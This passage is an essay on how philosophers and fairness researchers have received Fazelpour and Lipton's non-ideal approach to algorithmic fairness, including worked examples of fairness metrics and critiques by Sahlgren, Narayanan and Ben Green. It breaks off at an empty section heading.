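# Reception and criticism of Sina Fazelpour's non-ideal approach to algorithmic fairness

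## The argument Fazelpour and Lipton made in 2020

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether automated predictions treat people justly. The predictions come from machine-learning models, which find patterns in past cases and use them to score new ones. Employers, courts and welfare agencies use these scores to help decide whom to hire, detain or help. In most technical work in the field, researchers define fairness with a formula, measure how far a model departs from it, and adjust the model until the gap is small. In *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020), the philosopher Sina Fazelpour and the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton, then both at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that this approach repeats a mistake that some political philosophers had already identified in their own discipline. Philosophers and fairness researchers have since cited, revised and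 disputed the argument, and much of the dispute is about whether it makes it any clearer to practitioners what they should do.

The paper's argument is based on a parallel between two bodies of work, supported by one earlier empirical study. It reports no new experiment. An argument of this kind can expose a fault in a way of reasoning, but it can't establish how often that fault does harm.

### Ideal and non-ideal theory

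Ideal theory first describes a just world, then judges the actual world by how far it is from that ideal. John Rawls gave the approach its modern form in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he asked what principles would govern a perfectly just society. In that society, "Everyone is presumed to act justly", a line quoted in *Ideal and nonideal theory* (2015). Philosophers call the assumption that nearly everyone does what justice requires of them strict compliance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* points out that it leaves out crime and aggressive war. Rawls also assumed favourable conditions, meaning a society developed enough to make justice achievable.

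Rawls did not think that actual societies meet these conditions, and he considered the problems of unjust societies more pressing. But he held that philosophers need the ideal first to approach those problems systematically. The ideal then serves as a target for reform and a standard for measuring injustices, which Rawls would rank "by the extent of the deviation from perfect justice".

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen wanted people to remove injustices they can already recognize, and he denied that they need to settle what perfect justice is first. Kamm's *Sen on Justice and Rights* cites his comparison with art, in which a viewer can judge a particular Picasso worse than a particular Van Gogh without knowing what the perfect picture would be.

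Non-ideal theorists start from actual injustices, diagnose their causes, and work out who should do what about them. Fazelpour and Lipton rely most on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's version of this approach. In *The Imperative of Integration* (2010), her book on racial segregation in the United States, Anderson compares the reformer to a doctor whose patient complains of fatigue, insomnia and headaches. A doctor who only tries to close the gap between this patient and a healthy one prescribes sleeping pills and aspirin, and may miss depression or a brain tumour. Anderson thinks colour-blind policy involves the same error. If an ideal society would take no notice of race, the remedy for the present one appears to be ending race-conscious policies, whatever is actually keeping black Americans at a disadvantage.

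An ideal can also hide an injustice altogether. Anderson describes middle-class black buyers who can afford a house in a white neighbourhood but stay away because they expect hostility there. Someone who looks only at their income class would conclude that they declined an opportunity open to them, and would miss that, as black buyers, they lost access to the neighbourhood and to the personal contacts through which its residents hear about better jobs. A theory whose ideal society has no racial positions provides no way to recognise this loss.

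Anderson still uses ideals, but she treats an ideal as a hypothesis about what would solve an identified problem. People act on it, see whether the complaints that prompted it subside, and revise it if they do not. Ideal theorists, as Fazelpour and Lipton read them, measure practice against an ideal and never test the ideal itself empirically. Anderson's book did not settle how her approach works in detail, and in *Reply to Critics of The Imperative of Integration* (2014) she granted that her commentators had raised critically important questions about how a pragmatist should handle ideals. The diagnostic half of her method has also been criticized. Madva (2019) recounts the philosopher Tommie Shelby's complaint that Anderson follows a "medical model", in which grievances are treated as symptoms and social science supplies the cure.

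Valentini (2012), in *Ideal vs. Non-ideal Theory*, separates three contrasts that go by the name "ideal theory": full versus partial compliance, utopian versus realistic theory, and theories of a perfect end state versus theories of step-by-step improvement. Barrett (2026), in *Ideal and Non-Ideal Theory*, likewise treats the ideal's use as a benchmark and its use as a long-term target as separate questions. Fazelpour and Lipton draw on several of these distinctions. Their complaint about closing gaps concerns the perfect end state, while their complaint about responsibility concerns compliance, so a reader could accept either one and reject the other.

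### Fairness metrics and the impossibility results

A fairness metric is a formula that measures how far a model's predictions depart from some parity between groups. Let *Y* stand for the actual outcome, *Ŷ* for the model's prediction and *A* for a person's group, with 1 meaning that the outcome occurs or that the model predicts it. Much of the debate turns on three metrics:

- Statistical parity, also called demographic parity, holds when every group receives positive predictions at the same rate: P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A*) is the same for all groups.
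- Equalized odds holds when every group has the same true-positive rate, P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = 1, *A*), and the same false-positive rate, P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = 0, *A*).
- Predictive parity holds when, among people given a positive prediction, the same share in every group turn out positive: P(*Y* = 1 | *Ŷ* = 1, *A*) is the same for all groups.

Suppose a court uses a risk tool to decide whom to hold before trial. In this invented example, 50% of the 100 defendants in group A would reoffend if released, compared with 20% of the 100 in group B. These percentages are the groups' base rates, meaning the share of each group that has the outcome being predicted. In both groups, the tool correctly flags 80% of those who would reoffend and wrongly flags 20% of those who would not.

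| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Correctly labelled high risk | 40 | 16 |
| Wrongly labelled high risk | 10 | 16 |
| All labelled high risk | 50 | 32 |
| Share of labels that prove correct | 80% | 50% |

Equalized odds holds exactly. Predictive parity fails, because a high-risk label is correct 80% of the time for group A and only 50% of the time for group B. Statistical parity also fails, because 50% of group A is labeled high-risk, compared with 32% of group B.

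Redesigning the tool cannot generally avoid this. If *p* is the base rate, *t* the true-positive rate and *f* the false-positive rate, the share of labels that prove correct is *tp* / (*tp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). When two groups have the same *t* and *f* but a different *p*, that share must differ between them, unless the tool never flags anyone wrongly or never flags anyone rightly. If the court replaces the tool for group B with one that flags 20 people, 16 of them correctly, labels are 80% correct in both groups, which satisfies predictive parity. But this violates equalized odds, because people who would not reoffend face a 20% chance of a wrong label in group A and a 5% chance in group B.

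Alexandra Chouldechova, and separately Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, published the best-known proofs that an imperfect predictor cannot satisfy certain fairness metrics together when base rates differ between groups. Fazelpour and Lipton take these impossibility results as evidence that a single decision-maker cannot undo an unjust history through predictions alone. Practitioners face an awkward choice, since the proofs do not determine which metric to give up.

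### Fair machine learning as small-scale ideal theorizing

Rawls theorized about the basic institutions of whole societies, while a programmer adjusting a hiring model has a much narrower task. Fazelpour and Lipton acknowledge this difference by calling fair machine learning *small-scale* ideal theorizing, but they find the same three-step structure in both.

Researchers start by setting out an ideal of fairness. Some say that a fair system treats similar individuals similarly. Others say that it affects protected groups (those defined by race, sex, religion and the like) in the same way, that group membership makes no difference to its decisions, or that membership makes a difference only where the legitimate aims of the decision justify it. These ideals come from court cases such as *Griggs v. Duke Power*, from surveys of people's intuitions and, less often, from philosophers.

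Next they turn the ideal into a metric, making value judgements that the ideal does not settle. For example, if the ideal is that group membership should be irrelevant, a statistician might require that predictions be independent of group, which is statistical parity, while someone working with causal models might require that group membership have no average causal effect on the prediction. In the same case, one requirement can be met while the other is violated. The causal requirement also needs a trustworthy model of how the data arose, which is often unavailable.

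Finally, researchers minimize the deviation by transforming the training data, constraining the learning algorithm, or changing the score required for a positive decision. A typical formulation maximizes accuracy or another measure of usefulness while keeping the gap between groups below a set limit. In each case, researchers intervene only on the algorithm. The calculation does not account for how the disparity arose, what will happen after deployment, or which other institutions share responsibility.

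This description is persuasive for the work the paper cites. But the paper supports its claim that the description fits the *dominant* approach only with examples, without a systematic count of the literature.

### What goes wrong

Fazelpour and Lipton try to show that because the field reasons like ideal theory, it runs into the same problems. They begin with injustices that parity metrics cannot detect. They borrow the philosopher Joel Feinberg's distinction between cases where a person's due depends on what others receive and cases where it depends only on that person's own rights and deserts. For example, a judge might deny parole to every defendant without looking at the facts. No defendant would fare worse than another, but all would be denied a fair hearing. Statistical parity and equalized odds would both hold. Predictive parity would fail if base rates differed, but that failure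 would be unrelated to what the judge did wrong.

The metrics can also miss comparative injustices, because they compare only groups specified in advance. An employer who rates short or heavy workers lower for no good reason treats them unfairly relative to their colleagues, but a metric defined over race and sex will not detect this unfairness.

Fazelpour and Lipton also argue that the cause of a disparity matters. Most fairness metrics are symmetric, meaning that the score stays the same if the groups are swapped. Economists want that property in a measure of income inequality, where it does not matter who holds the money, but in judging discrimination it matters a great deal which group is worse off. Fazelpour and Lipton compare two gaps in American higher education. The gap between white and East Asian students appears to favour the Asian students and arose despite a history of discrimination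 against them, while the gap between white and black students arose because of such a history. Both gaps violate statistical parity, so a university that simply enforced parity would treat them as the same kind of fault.

Fazelpour and Lipton do not think causal metrics solve this problem. Such metrics are usually used for auditing, to trace the paths by which race or sex influences a prediction. The findings still have to be connected to what the particular decision-maker is permitted or obligated to do, and to the effects a proposed correction would have.

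Fazelpour and Lipton argue that enforcing parity can do damage, drawing on a 2018 study by Lipton, Chouldechova and Julian McAuley that used real data on admissions to a graduate programme in computer science. The study examined algorithms that must admit men and women at equal rates but may not consider gender when scoring an applicant. An algorithm under both constraints uses proxies for gender, such as an applicant's subfield, since more women apply in human-computer interaction and more men in machine learning. It can therefore raise the share of women by favouring all applicants in human-computer interaction.

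In an invented example, each subfield has 100 applicants and the programme has 40 places. At first it admits 30% of applicants in machine learning and 10% in human-computer interaction, with men and women admitted at the same rate within each subfield. The algorithm then sets both rates to 20%, so applicants in human-computer interaction gain.

| Applicants | Admitted at first | Admitted under parity |
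|---|---|---|
| 20 women in machine learning | 6 | 4 |
| 80 men in machine learning | 24 | 16 |
| 60 women in human-computer interaction | 6 | 12 |
| 40 men in human-computer interaction | 4 | 8 |

Women's overall admission rate rises from 15% to 20% and men's falls from 23% to 20%, so statistical parity now holds. But women lose a third of their places in machine learning, where they are scarcest, while men's places in human-computer interaction double. Future applicants may notice this, and Fazelpour and Lipton warn that the policy would steer women towards the subfields where they are already well represented and reinforce the stereotype behind the original imbalance.

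This example is the most concrete evidence in the paper, but it only concerns algorithms that combine parity with blindness to gender. An algorithm that could use gender openly might admit more women within each subfield. The effect on later applicants is a prediction about incentives, which the admissions data did not test. The example does show that a model can perfectly satisfy its chosen metric while making things worse for some of the people the metric was meant to help.

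The remaining objection is about responsibility. Suppose a hiring model scores one group lower, and the gap arises through unequal schooling. A table of the model's correct and incorrect predictions doesn't show how much responsibility for the gap belongs to the employer and how much to the schools. Fazelpour and Lipton link this to strict compliance, the assumption that everyone behaves justly. An ideal built on that assumption gives little help to someone whose neighbours behave unjustly. The parallel is looser here than elsewhere, because fairness metrics leave other people's behaviour out rather than assuming it is just.

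Non-ideal theory does not readily answer the employer's question either. Valentini imagines Sandra, a wealthy woman in an unjust society where nobody else gives their fair share to the poor. She could give far more than her share at little cost, and many people would think she should. In another case, Jason could protest alone against the jailing of an activist, but he would achieve nothing and only attract hostility, and it is not obvious that he must do even his share. Valentini doubts that any master principle covers such cases and suggests only that people do what is reasonably within their power. An employer who corrects for bad schools may resemble Sandra or Jason, depending on what the correction would achieve.

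Fazelpour and Lipton worry that a firm can carry on as before, pick a parity metric its model happens to satisfy, and present the result as proof that the model is fair. Their example is the hiring platform Pymetrics, which relied on statistical parity alone to advertise its system as "proven to be free of gender and ethnic bias". They assign part of the blame to researchers, who often present their metrics as definitions of fairness. They still see a use for the metrics, since a disparity can be a good reason to investigate, but they object to treating the investigation as finished once the disparity is gone.

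### What they propose instead

In the alternative Fazelpour and Lipton propose, decision-makers first need to understand the mechanisms that produce an injustice and those through which a remedy would act. They argue that anyone who builds a causal model must decide what to simplify and what to leave out, and that these decisions have moral as well as scientific consequences. They use race as an example. Research in psychology and sociology indicates that unemployment, imprisonment and poverty affect how people classify a person's race and how that person identifies. If so, a model that treats race as a fixed trait, unaffected by the other variables, would misdescribe the injustice it is supposed to explain.

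Fazelpour and Lipton also want researchers to treat deployment as a social intervention and study its effects on the wider system, including the people who use the predictions, over longer periods. Most studies of fair machine learning are local and static, examining one model's accuracy and fairness scores at one moment. They note that studies of effects over time have sometimes counted against the proposed fix. In the admissions case, a department would want to know why so few women apply in machine learning, and who applies the year after the policy changes, before deciding whether an algorithm is the right place to intervene.

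Fazelpour and Lipton say that this work will require human judgement for the foreseeable future, because the variables in a standard fairness metric do not contain enough information to replace it. They also concede that a reader who accepts every objection still faces a "pragmatic question of what precisely a non-ideal approach might look like in practice". They answer with a set of requirements for an adequate analysis, which some later readers have found too vague. The paper does not work through any case from diagnosis to decision.

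## How philosophers and fairness researchers have cited and revised the argument

Some later authors borrow the 2020 paper's distinction between ideal and non-ideal theory, some borrow its criticisms, and at least one tries to supply the account of non-ideal practice that it left open. Whether an author who cites the paper agrees with it depends on how they use it.

### What citing papers take from it

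Tang, Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning*, survey the field's definitions of fairness and sort them using concepts from political philosophy. Their running example is a music school choosing students for its violin programme. Someone who doubts that the admissions are fair could describe a fair process and compare the school's process with it, or start from the biases in current admissions and look for something better. The survey cites Fazelpour and Lipton for connecting this contrast with machine learning but doesn't argue for either method.

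In *Developing a Philosophical Framework for Fair Machine Learning*, Michelson (2023) cites Fazelpour and Lipton's objections to ask how abstract a concept of fairness should be, but keeps fairness metrics. The paper is about pricing algorithms that may learn to hold prices above the competitive level without any agreement among sellers. In 2011, booksellers' pricing programs on Amazon kept raising prices in response to one another until a book on developmental biology cost more than $20 million. Overpricing harms every buyer, so a metric that compares groups may not detect the harm. Michelson proposes that researchers choose one area of social life, list the harms that could arise there, and build each metric around a named harm. They could then continue "much as they were before".

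That lesson is narrower than the one in the 2020 paper. It answers the complaint that parity metrics miss injustices that involve no comparison between groups, since a researcher can measure an overcharge against a competitive price. But it leaves the complaint about responsibility unanswered, because if two sellers' programs push prices up together, the size of the overcharge doesn't show which seller should lower its price.

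Michelson and two of the survey's three authors worked in the philosophy department at Carnegie Mellon, the university where Fazelpour and Lipton wrote their paper, so these citations are weak evidence of how far the argument has spread. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022), a review of criticisms of the field, cites the paper for a stronger claim than Fazelpour and Lipton make: in an unjust world, it is "meaningless" to discuss the fairness of an algorithm's decisions without considering their wider setting. Fazelpour and Lipton accept that a disparity can be a good reason to investigate. The review's conclusion is also milder than that claim, recommending technical fairness methods as one part of broader solutions.

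### Sahlgren's six non-ideal approaches

The most developed response comes from Otto Sahlgren, in *When the Ideal Does Not Compute* (2024). He addresses what a non-ideal approach would look like in practice, a question the 2020 paper left open. Political philosophers use "non-ideal theory" in several senses, and Sahlgren matches six of these senses to existing work on machine learning. He offers that work as illustration and does not claim that the researchers behind it would accept his labels.

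A *negativist* identifies a particular wrong, explains it and reduces it, without relying on a conception of a fair model. Sahlgren's example is a proposal by Hutchinson and Mitchell that researchers spend less effort on formalizing fairness and more on finding the causes of unfairness in models. The negativist resembles Anderson's doctor, who starts with the patient's complaint, but she still needs some theory of which disparities are wrong.

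A *comparativist* follows Sen and ranks the models that an institution could build. Lee and Floridi take this approach to mortgage lending, where they would judge a model by whether it improves on the existing process in several respects. This approach can change a decision in the invented court from the previous section. The court's replacement tool for group B identifies as many reoffenders as the original with fewer wrong labels, but it violates equalized odds, so a court that only wanted to minimize deviation from that metric would reject it.

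A comparativist would adopt the replacement, because 12 people escape a wrong label and nobody's label gets worse. People in group A who would not reoffend could still complain that they now face a higher risk of a wrong label than their counterparts in group B. The court would have reason to look for a better tool for them as well. The choice is harder when each tool does better in some respects and worse in others, because the court then has to decide how much each kind of error matters. (Sahlgren's own table of definitions prints the formula for equal true-positive rates under the name "predictive parity", which is a different metric.)

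A *transitional* theorist keeps the fairness metric as a long-term target. There may be no current model that can satisfy it, so the institution plans a series of steps, some of them outside the software, and checks that each is feasible, effective and morally permissible. Sahlgren points to research by Liu and colleagues on the delayed effects of fairness interventions, which can eventually harm the group they first helped. For instance, a bank that lowers its lending threshold for one group may leave more of that group's members with a default on their records.

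The other three approaches bring in facts that standard methods leave out. One adds *upstream* facts, which concern past injustice. Herington has shown that predictions can satisfy many standard metrics while tracking historical injustice. Sahlgren places Fazelpour and Lipton in this group because they want to know what produced a disparity before anyone corrects it.

Another looks at what happens after an algorithm makes a prediction about someone. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* describes an experiment in which Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked participants to rule on defendants before trial. After seeing the algorithm's assessment, participants on average rated black defendants as riskier than the algorithm had and white defendants as less risky, a difference that an audit of the algorithm alone would not have detected.

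The last approach assumes *partial compliance*, meaning that some people will not do what justice requires. Sahlgren's example is a 2021 paper that Fazelpour and Lipton wrote with Jessica Dai, in which decision-makers who use unfair policies can prevent a fair distribution across a whole population, even when others constrain their own models. Sahlgren takes three views from the political theorist Richard North on what a compliant decision-maker then owes: the same share as before, that share plus what others failed to give, or nothing. He does not choose between them, so an employer whose applicants come from unequal schools would get three incompatible answers about what it owes.

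### Whether the distinction survives

Sahlgren argues that these approaches can work alongside standard methods. He relies on the political philosophers Alan Hamlin and Zofia Stemplowska, who distinguish the theory of ideals, about what values such as fairness are and how they relate to each other, from the theory of institutional design, about how to put values into practice. On their account, the dispute between ideal and non-ideal theory concerns design, and a design can be more or less ideal in several respects at once. For example, a ten-year simulation of lending that assumed perfectly honest banks would be realistic about time but highly idealized about compliance.

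Sahlgren reserves "algorithmic fairness" for the theory of ideals and "fair machine learning" for the theory of design. He objects to Fazelpour and Lipton's statement that the purpose of fairness tools is to produce just allocations in an unjust world. Researchers have many aims, he says, and some only want to explain what fairness in prediction is.

This objection does little to weaken Fazelpour and Lipton's argument. Under Sahlgren's own division, researchers who only want to explain fairness are working on the theory of ideals. Fazelpour and Lipton mainly criticize people who build a metric into a working system, which Sahlgren classes as institutional design. Anyone who recommends such a system to a court or an employer is giving advice about an unjust world, whatever their theoretical interests.

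He also warns that people making non-ideal compromises can lose sight of the ideal, because a series of "second-best" solutions may never produce a more just society. Fazelpour and Lipton partly answer this by following Anderson in revising an ideal when the complaints behind it persist. But complaints can also fade because people give up, and Anderson's black home buyers may never complain about the contacts they lose. A long-term target that included access to such contacts would help prevent that loss from being overlooked.

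Anderson would revise either the ideal or the steps toward it in light of experience, while a transitional theorist would revise only the steps. Still, a transitional theorist could want a colour-blind society eventually and support race-conscious admissions now. Holding a distant ideal does not commit anyone to the mistake Anderson described, which comes from trying to close the gap between society and the ideal directly. Fazelpour and Lipton allow for this by directing their criticism at "naive" applications of ideal thinking.

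Sahlgren makes his most damaging point in a footnote, where he denies that ideal theorizing is to blame for the flaws in fairness metrics. He agrees that the metrics are often vague, easy to misuse and miss some injustices, but argues that a non-ideal theory could be just as abstract and incomplete. Fazelpour and Lipton support their case against ideal theorizing by showing that fair machine learning has the same problems as ideal theory. This resemblance is much weaker evidence if those problems can arise under any method.

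The footnote weakens the 2020 paper's case about overlooked injustices more than its case about causes and responsibility. A richer ideal could include the right to a fair hearing, and the judge who denies parole to everyone would then fail to meet it. But even a complete description of justice in university admissions would not show why so few women now apply to study machine learning, or who ought to do something about it.

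Sahlgren's evidence, like the 2020 paper's, is conceptual. He sorts existing research and does not apply the six approaches to a single case. This sorting shows that the approaches differ and can be combined, but not which would best serve a court or a bank.

### Philosophers who defend fairness metrics

Other philosophers have defended fairness metrics directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* reviews much of this debate but does not cite Fazelpour and Lipton, so the arguments it describes are best read as independent of theirs. Much of the debate began with COMPAS, a tool that many American courts use to predict reoffending. In 2016 the news site ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly labelled black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Yet black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend.

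Brian Hedden argues that the meaning of the score is what matters, and he defends *calibration within groups*. This requires that among people with risk score *s*, the share who turn out positive is *s* in every group: P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*, *A*) = *s*. If this fails, the same score is different evidence about people in different groups, which Hedden thinks amounts to treating them differently because of their group. Lily Hu replies that people belong to many groups at once. Unless a tool is perfectly accurate, calibrating it for black and white defendants will leave it miscalibrated for some other grouping, so calibration cannot guarantee that a score means the same thing for everyone.

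Hedden's argument uses invented groups, the occupants of two rooms, whereas Fazelpour and Lipton would insist on groups with a history. His conclusion is still compatible with theirs, because treating calibration as necessary for fairness does not settle whether a calibrated tool does harm or who should respond if it does.

Benjamin Eva's proposal is harder to reconcile with Fazelpour and Lipton's position. He thinks differences between groups' average risk scores should match differences in their base rates, because treating two groups as equally risky is unfair when one is riskier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers airport security as a counterexample, since screening everyone equally seems fair even though passengers differ in risk. Fazelpour and Lipton's argument also suggests asking why the base rates differ before deciding that scores should reflect the difference.

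Some philosophers accept that injustice matters but still defend a fairness metric. David Gray Grant supports equalized odds and draws attention to poor people who would repay a loan but have few of the characteristics that predict repayment. Their disadvantage makes it hard for them to show that they are good risks. Seth Lazar and Jake Stone call a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and could be improved without unreasonably burdening others. They think the difference in accuracy matters partly because of past injustice.

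*Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) goes further and rejects purely statistical criteria for fairness. It compares policing algorithms that use historical crime data with ones that use video footage. Both kinds produce unequal error rates across racial groups, and race influences the output of both, so neither statistical nor causal criteria can explain the intuition that the two kinds of algorithm differ morally.

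Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, defend a narrower role for group metrics. They begin with an ideal distribution among individuals, such as equal outcomes or enough for everyone. No real system achieves it, so some people get less than they should, and group metrics measure whether those shortfalls affect one group more than others. An institution would have to assess both how close individuals come to the ideal and how the remaining errors are distributed across groups.

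This helps with the judge who denies parole to everyone. The judge satisfies equalized odds, but fails the test for individuals if the chosen ideal gives each defendant what they deserve. If the ideal is the same outcome for everyone, the judge passes both tests. The proposal therefore depends on choosing the right ideal, and it barely addresses procedure, which Hertweck and colleagues set aside. They also warn practitioners not to treat a satisfied metric as proof of justice, which is close to Fazelpour and Lipton's view.

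### Fairness as a category error

Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, reaches some of the same conclusions as the 2020 paper without citing it. Narayanan, a computer scientist and co-author of a textbook on fair machine learning, argues that fairness is a property of the whole decision-making system, including the organization, its staff and the people it judges, and that it is a mistake to look for it in an algorithm's statistical properties.

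He argues that even if ProPublica had found no racial disparity in COMPAS, it would still be an open question whether a state may jail people for crimes they have not yet committed. Hiring software raises a similar problem. One video-interview tool gave the same candidate a much higher score when journalists digitally added a bookshelf to the background. Even if such a tool scored every racial group equally, employers would be making people perform for a machine that may not measure anything relevant to the job. Employers mostly use these tools for low-paid work, and a metric applied to one system at a time cannot detect that pattern.

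Narayanan wants researchers to study "algorithmic bureaucracies", meaning organizations that divide decisions between officials and software. He draws on Charles Lindblom's 1959 account of public administration, in which officials discover what they value by comparing and choosing between particular policies, rather than settling their values first and then finding the best policy. Lindblom's account resembles Sahlgren's comparativism, and it creates a difficulty for machine learning, where someone has to specify a goal in advance.

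He also thinks researchers can quantify questions that fairness metrics ignore. Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked survey respondents whether they would rather be the victim of a given crime or spend a given amount of time in jail. They concluded from the answers that no existing risk tool can identify defendants dangerous enough to justify detention before trial. Their result concerns what the state owes any defendant, regardless of group.

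Narayanan relies on selected cases and acknowledges some that support the fairness movement. For example, Amazon scrapped a biased résumé screener, and British police changed a risk tool after criticism that it flagged too many people from poor neighbourhoods. He also admits it is hard to test whether small fixes delay deeper reform.

Narayanan disagrees with Fazelpour and Lipton about who should decide what an institution owes. In 2016 an investigation found that white residents were more than twice as likely as black residents to live where Amazon offered free same-day delivery. The company said it had chosen the areas by cost and efficiency. Fazelpour and Lipton would ask what caused the gap and how much of it was Amazon's responsibility. Narayanan thinks scholars cannot settle the question of responsibility by argument and should try to change public opinion instead.

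*Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on how difficult that would be. It cites the 2020 paper among calls to recognize that algorithms operate in unjust settings, and tests whether recognizing this changes people's minds. In two experiments, a total of 1,193 participants judged algorithms used in hiring or bail decisions. The algorithms favoured historically marginalized groups, favoured privileged groups, or treated everyone alike. Some participants first read two paragraphs about past and continuing discrimination in the relevant area.

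Lima and colleagues expected the paragraphs to raise support for algorithms that favour marginalized groups, but found no effect. In the hiring experiment, liberals rated those algorithms as highly as ones that treat groups equally, while conservatives thought them as unfair as ones that favour privileged groups. In the bail experiment, opinions differed by race. The text was short and named no particular groups, so a fuller argument might have had more effect. But participants also disagreed about which groups, if any, are marginalized, which is one of the first things a non-ideal diagnosis has to establish.

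## How Ben Green's critique compares

In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2022), Ben Green criticizes the same kind of research as the 2020 paper but builds his argument around one example, the American practice of jailing defendants before trial because a court thinks they are likely to commit crimes. Green is a University of Michigan researcher who trained in applied mathematics and once worked as a data scientist for the City of Boston. His in-depth analysis of this policy can show how well a way of reasoning applies to real institutions, but not what happens when officials adopt that reasoning.

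### Formal and substantive fairness

Green's main distinction, between formal and substantive equality, comes from law and philosophy. Formal equality means judging everyone by the same standard, using only their characteristics at the moment of decision. A college that admits students purely on grades and test scores satisfies it, even if black applicants attended far worse schools. Substantive equality aims to abolish social hierarchies, meaning caste-like arrangements in which dominant groups treat others as inferior.

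Green argues that most technical work on fairness is formal because it examines only the inputs and outputs of a single decision. His alternative, substantive algorithmic fairness, asks whether and how algorithms can help reduce social hierarchy. He does not want anyone to turn it into another metric.

Green draws his remedies from three scholars who faced similar dilemmas. The legal scholar Martha Minow observed that treating everyone alike can preserve past disadvantage, while special treatment can stigmatize the people it is meant to help. Elizabeth Anderson found a similar dilemma in theories that compensate people for bad luck, since refusing aid blames them for their misfortune and giving it because they are inferior expresses contempt. Joseph Fishkin, also a legal scholar, studied contests for scarce opportunities in which one group's gain is another's loss. All three concluded that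 the dilemma looks inescapable only to someone who considers the decision in isolation.

Green derives the *relational response* from Anderson and Minow, and the *structural response* from Fishkin. The relational response reduces the disparity that exists before the decision is made, and the structural response reduces the harm to people who are judged unfavourably. In college admissions, the relational response would give black children better schooling, and the structural response would create more ways to live comfortably without a degree.

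### The pretrial case

Green's method has three steps: diagnose the inequality, identify reforms that would address it, and only then ask whether algorithms can help.

The diagnosis consists of asking whether the disparity in the data reflects a social hierarchy and whether the decision makes that hierarchy worse. For pretrial detention, Green answers yes to both. In the data he cites, black defendants reoffend at higher rates than white defendants, which he attributes to past and present discrimination, not inherent criminality. He also accepts that biased arrest records do not explain the whole gap, so better data would not remove it. Detention then adds to the disadvantage by taking away defendants' freedom, making conviction more likely and reducing their chances of later employment.

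For the relational response, Green suggests wider access to education, welfare and affordable housing, citing research that links each to lower crime. He would also decriminalize conduct that lawmakers made criminal in order to subjugate minorities. But a policy that reduces crime does not necessarily narrow the gap between groups. If the base rates in the invented court halved, from 50% and 20% to 25% and 10%, the same tool's high-risk labels would be correct 57% of the time for group A and 31% for group B. To narrow the gap, the reforms would have to help the disadvantaged group more.

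Green's structural response would have courts detain fewer people, support those at high risk, and limit the damage detention does to later trials and careers. Several jurisdictions have stopped seeking detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies, and Green reports that they saw no increase in reoffending. He also cites a study by Will Dobbie, Jacob Goldin and Crystal Yang, who used the random assignment of judges to estimate the effects of detention. They found that detention prevents some crime in the short term but increases it later, with no net effect.

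This evidence is strongest for the easier cases. The jurisdictions changed their policy for less serious charges, and comparing strict and lenient judges is informative about defendants on whom judges disagree. Neither provides much evidence about defendants whom almost any judge would detain.

Green considers algorithms at the third step, and mostly for uses outside the courtroom. He points to machine learning that helps vulnerable tenants in New York, and to software that several states use to clear criminal records faster. A court could also use risk predictions to decide who gets support. He does not think any of these tools would solve the problems of pretrial detention, and he expects the third step to show that many algorithms are unnecessary or harmful.

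Green gathered existing policies and showed where they would fit in his three steps, but no court or legislature arrived at these reforms by following those steps. The case therefore shows that his method identifies options that a comparison of metrics would leave out, but not that officials who used it would choose well or produce fairer results. Green himself notes that reformers expected risk assessments to increase pretrial release but were disappointed, largely because judges responded to the recommendations in punitive and racially biased ways. He recommends running experiments before deploying any algorithm, and his own method needs a comparable test.

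### Two interpretations of the impossibility results

Fazelpour and Lipton interpret the impossibility results as a limit on what one decision-maker can do, since a court controls its predictions but not the base rates, which depend on the wider society and its many other institutions. They also draw the lesson for philosophers that an agent who cannot match the ideal in every respect at once cannot tell from the ideal alone which discrepancy to reduce.

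Green treats the results as a reason to change the conditions that create the conflict. He argues that the conflict becomes troubling when members of an oppressed group more often have the trait that counts against people, and policy then punishes people for having it. The relational response addresses the group's higher rate of the trait, and the structural response addresses the policy that punishes it.

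The table uses the invented court to show what each response can achieve, changing one thing at a time. In the original example, high-risk labels were correct 80% of the time for group A and 50% for group B. On the left, both base rates are 50% and the tool is as imperfect as before. On the right, the base rates are the original ones, but the tool makes no mistakes.

| | Equal base rates: A | Equal base rates: B | Perfect prediction: A | Perfect prediction: B |
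|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would reoffend | 50 | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| Correctly labelled high risk | 40 | 40 | 50 | 20 |
| Wrongly labelled high risk | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| All labelled high risk | 50 | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| Share of labels that prove correct | 80% | 80% | 100% | 100% |

With equal base rates, the tool satisfies equalized odds, predictive parity and statistical parity together. But this alone does not mean that anyone is better off. In this version, 30 more people in group B reoffend than before. The tool would also satisfy all three metrics if both base rates were 20%. Green wants change in that direction because he aims to lower the risk in the disadvantaged group.

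Perfect prediction also satisfies equalized odds and predictive parity. Yet a court that jailed everyone labelled high risk would jail 50% of group A and 20% of group B. Green objects that such a system would punish black communities for the conditions that discrimination imposed on them, while appearing fair. The system would fail statistical parity, so one standard metric does detect the gap, but enforcing parity wouldn't help much. If the court kept the total at 70 detentions and jailed 35 people from each group, it would release 15 people in group A who would reoffend and jail 15 in group B who would not.

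Green's two responses therefore "escape" impossibility in different ways. The relational response can remove the mathematical conflict. The structural response leaves every number in the original example unchanged, but if a high-risk label led to housing or treatment, someone wrongly labeled high-risk would receive unnecessary help instead of going to jail.

Fazelpour and Lipton call the impossibility results a "frank confirmation of the fact that we do not live in an ideal world". This goes too far, because base rates can differ without injustice. Breast cancer is much rarer in men than in women, so the results would still apply to an imperfect screening tool in a perfectly just society. Green handles this better in his first step, where he asks whether a difference reflects hierarchy before treating it as a reason for reform.

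### Convergence without influence

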